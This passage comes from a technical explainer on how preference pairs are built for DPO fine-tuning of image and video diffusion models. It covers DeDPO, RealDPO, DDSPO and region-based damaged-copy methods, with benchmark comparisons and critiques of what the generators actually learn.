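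| Human, all pairs | 29.1 | 30.1 |

This is better evidence that training on a quarter of the human labels can work almost as well as training on all of them. But with the selected Pick-a-Pic pairs and Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO closed only 39% of the gap between mixed and full human labelling on the same ImageReward measure, although it closed the whole gap on PickScore.

With 1,250 human labels, DeDPO's PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 barely changed when the number of machine-labelled pairs rose from about 3,800 (21.91) to 98,800 (21.89). The extra machine labels therefore didn't improve the score, but the correction seems to have prevented the decline they caused in the baseline.

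Pham and colleagues also replaced Qwen2.5-VL's labels with human labels, 20% of which they had reversed at random. The error rate was similar, yet PickScore fell from 21.71 to 21.49 for the baseline and from 21.91 to 21.72 for DeDPO, so random errors did more harm than the VLM's systematic ones. This may be because the VLM mostly errs on close pairs, where the label matters less, while random reversals also affect obvious ones. Three loss functions designed to withstand noisy labels, none of which uses human labels to find out which way the VLM errs, scored between 21.52 and 21.64 on Qwen2.5-VL's labels, no better than the baseline.

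In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared images from Stable Diffusion XL for 200 prompts. For general preference and visual appeal, it preferred the DeDPO model to the one trained entirely on human labels in about 57% of cases, and the human-label model in 27% to 31%. This gap is odd because DeDPO aims to reproduce human labelling and the two models have nearly the same PickScore. Gemini may share some of Qwen2.5-VL's preferences, but that can't fully explain the result. Gemini also preferred DeDPO to the mixed baseline in 76% to 78% of cases, and the baseline should have absorbed more of Qwen2.5-VL's preferences.

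### Photorealism against the prompt

Pham and colleagues looked at pairs on which Qwen2.5-VL and people disagreed. They found that people often chose the more realistic image, even when it lacked a requested detail or ignored a requested style. Qwen2.5-VL favoured the image that better matched the prompt's content and style, but often failed to connect terms such as "8k" with realistic texture.

DeDPO treats the human choice as correct in all such cases. If the prompt asks for a painting and the person picks an image that looks like a photograph, the correction trains the generator to give up the requested style. That is acceptable if the developer wants to match the tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users, but a developer who cares more about following prompts might prefer the VLM's labels for these pairs. Even an unbiased estimate of people's choices would not measure how well an image follows its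 prompt.

### Real videos as winners

With pairs ordered by construction, nobody has to judge the outputs at all. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDPO*, developed such a method for videos of people in motion, where every clip from a generator may be bad. In one of their examples, three clips for the same prompt all have badly drawn limbs, so any winner among them would be a poor model to learn from. They use a real video instead:

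1. They collect clips of everyday actions, such as eating, walking and sports, from Pexels, a stock-footage site. A VLM removes poor clips, and people check the rest.
2. A video model writes a caption for each clip.
3. CogVideoX-5B, the generator they want to tune, makes three clips from each caption with different random noise.
4. The real clip becomes the winner and the three generated clips become losers in a Diffusion-DPO loss. The loss measures errors in the predicted clean video instead of the predicted noise.

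The reference model also slowly follows the tuned one during training. No reward model orders the pairs, so the generator has none to exploit.

Ten people judged the results on 18 test cases. LiFT and VideoAlign, the two methods used for comparison, both depend on reward models.

| Training of CogVideoX-5B | Overall | Motion | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.2 | 59.1 | 68.4 |
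| VideoAlign | 61.0 | 57.2 | 68.8 |
| LiFT | 67.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| RealDPO | 73.3 | 71.0 | 77.0 |

The paper calls these numbers win rates, but win rates among five models would average 50, and the overall scores average 65. They look more like ratings on a five-point scale, converted to percentages. If so, RealDPO raised the overall rating from about 3.3 to 3.7.

The most informative comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on real clips, which made the generator worse. Training it to prefer real clips over its own improved it, so the rejected clips seem to matter. VideoAlign also trains with a form of DPO, on generated clips only, but it differs from RealDPO in both its data and how it orders the pairs.

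Automatic measures hardly changed. On VBench, a standard set of video measures, motion smoothness went from 98.2 to 98.3 and the aesthetic score from 59.6 to 61.4. Qwen2-VL's motion rating rose from 90.2 to 91.7 on the 18 test cases but fell from 89.9 to 89.5 on VBench's prompts. Cheng, Yang and colleagues argue that such tools measure human movement poorly, which is also why they avoid reward models. If they are right, the evidence for RealDPO comes mainly from those 18 test cases.

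### Full prompts against damaged ones

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, DDSPO, that builds preference pairs without real images or a labeller. It takes 200,000 prompts from users and randomly deletes 40% to 70% of the tokens in each. The generator makes the winner from the full prompt and the loser from the shortened one. For example, "A red bicycle leaning against a blue door" might become "bicycle against door", and an image made from the shortened prompt is less likely to have the right colours.

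Ordinary Diffusion-DPO could train on these pairs directly. DDSPO also changes what the network has to predict. Instead of the noise that the training program added, the targets are the frozen reference model's own predictions, made with the full prompt for the winner and with the damaged prompt for the loser. The tuned model always receives the full prompt. Write

- d_w for the squared distance between the tuned model's prediction and the target on the noisy winner
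- d_l for the same distance on the noisy loser
- r_l for the value of d_l before any training

The loss is

−log sigmoid(−B[d_w − (d_l − r_l)])

Before training, the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so d_w is zero, and any change in the tuned model's prediction on the winner can only increase it. Training can therefore lower the loss only by moving the tuned model's prediction on the loser away from the damaged-prompt prediction.

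Suppose that the two noisy images are almost the same, as they can be at the noisiest timesteps, and that the reference model predicts 0.50 for some value with the full prompt and 0.30 with the damaged one. If the tuned model predicts 0.60, then d_w = 0.01, d_l = 0.09 and r_l = 0.04, so the bracket is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. At 0.70 the bracket is −0.08. The loss keeps falling as the prediction moves further past 0.50, even though the winner's term is meant to keep it there. Classifier-free guidance similarly exaggerates the difference between predictions with and without the prompt, so DDSPO may work partly by building stronger guidance into the network's weights.

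The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fit this interpretation. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real photographs, and a lower score is better.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 31.5 | 13.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the same pairs | 48.4 | 37.2 | 18.02 |
| DDSPO | 50.5 | 38.2 | 16.39 |
| DDSPO, unrelated images as losers | 48.9 | 38.4 | – |
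| DDSPO, prompts rewritten to be less attractive | 47.6 | 36.2 | – |

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO achieved about three quarters of DDSPO's improvement on GenEval, so most of the benefit came from the pairs and not from the new targets. In the fourth row, the losers were images made for other prompts, and the method kept most of its gain. In the last row, a language model rewrote the prompts to make the images uglier, not to leave things out, yet GenEval rose by nearly two thirds as much as with deleted words. If the generator were learning only from the specific details missing in each loser, these changes should have reduced the gains more. A general increase in the prompt's influence would explain the results better.

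FID got worse with both methods. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a shift away from the photographs in the comparison set, but stronger guidance also tends to reduce variety, which can raise FID.

DDSPO also works on stronger generators. It raised Stable Diffusion XL's GenEval score from 52.3 to 60.5 and that of SANA, a flow-matching model, from 68.1 to 72.7. CaPO, which needs three reward models, reached 59.0 with Stable Diffusion XL.

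To make images more attractive, Kim and colleagues trained on the prompts rewritten to produce less attractive ones. Stable Diffusion XL's PickScore rose from 22.27 to 22.70, slightly above the 22.61 of Diffusion-DPO with Pick-a-Pic's human labels but below SPO's 23.11. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, these prompts raised HPSv2 more than deleting words did (27.51 against 27.28), while deleting words raised GenEval more. How the prompts are damaged therefore influences what the generator learns, even if part of the improvement is general.

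### When the order is right but the lesson is wrong

A generator can learn something unintended from a pair even when the better output is known. In RealDPO, every winner is stock footage and every loser comes from CogVideoX. Real and generated clips probably differ in grain, colour and lighting in almost every pair, whether or not the generated clip has a deformed limb. These differences don't average out across pairs, because the real clip is always the winner. The generator could therefore lower the loss by imitating the look of stock footage, without learning how people move.

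The higher motion ratings suggest that the generator learned something about movement, though testers may also rate motion more generously in clips that look professionally shot. A control could pair shaky, badly lit real clips with generated clips that have no visible faults. If training on those pairs raised the motion ratings just as much, the generator would have been learning to make clips look real rather than to improve their motion. RDPO, a related method that Cheng, Yang and colleagues describe, reduces this problem by producing both clips in a pair from real videos through controlled noising, so neither is untouched footage.

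In *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) match the pairs more closely by using a damaged copy of the real video as the loser. They play the video backwards, shuffle a block of up to a fifth of its frames, or add blur, colour shifts and noise. Both clips have the same people, lighting and camera, so the damage is the only difference. Damaging a real video also saves computation, since generating a single 720p video with CogVideoX can take 550 seconds on a high-end GPU.

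But the damage may not resemble the generator's own faults. A generator that never shows people walking backwards gains little from learning to avoid it. Sometimes the order isn't right either, since a swinging pendulum looks equally natural when played in reverse. Heavy blur or noise also makes a pair trivially easy to rank, and Poly-DPO gives such pairs less weight because they encourage overfitting. In RealDPO, by contrast, the losers contain the generator's actual mistakes, but the pairs also include every other difference between real and generated video.

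Training on perfectly matched pairs can still harm parts of the image that have no fault. Wu, Kag and colleagues blurred the centres of 5,195 real images and compared the network's errors on the blurred and original versions. The errors on the blurred versions were also higher in the untouched areas, and the difference grew with the blur. The researchers conclude that training a model to avoid the blur would also make it worse at the surrounding areas, because DPO raises the error on the losing image.

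One remedy is to restrict the loss to the damaged region, as *ArtiFix* does for its video repairs. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) combines this with another way of ordering pairs. It adds noise only to a chosen region of a driving video, lightly for the winner and heavily for the loser. The order is certain, but it reflects how hard the region is to restore, not whether the traffic in it behaves plausibly. The method also adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the region, and *Reg-DPO* (2025) similarly uses fine-tuning to regularise DPO for video. Such a term pushes the generator to keep its error on the winner low, which the margin alone doesn't do.

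The choice of region also matters. *GenLPO* (2026) describes an earlier method, LocalDPO, that regenerates randomly selected regions of real videos. A random region may contain nothing that is difficult for the generator. *GenLPO* instead examines complete driving videos from the generator, finds regions with mismatched objects or inconsistent geometry, and builds its pairs there. This makes the losers' faults relevant while keeping the comparison local, but it again requires a judge to find those regions and verify the pairs.
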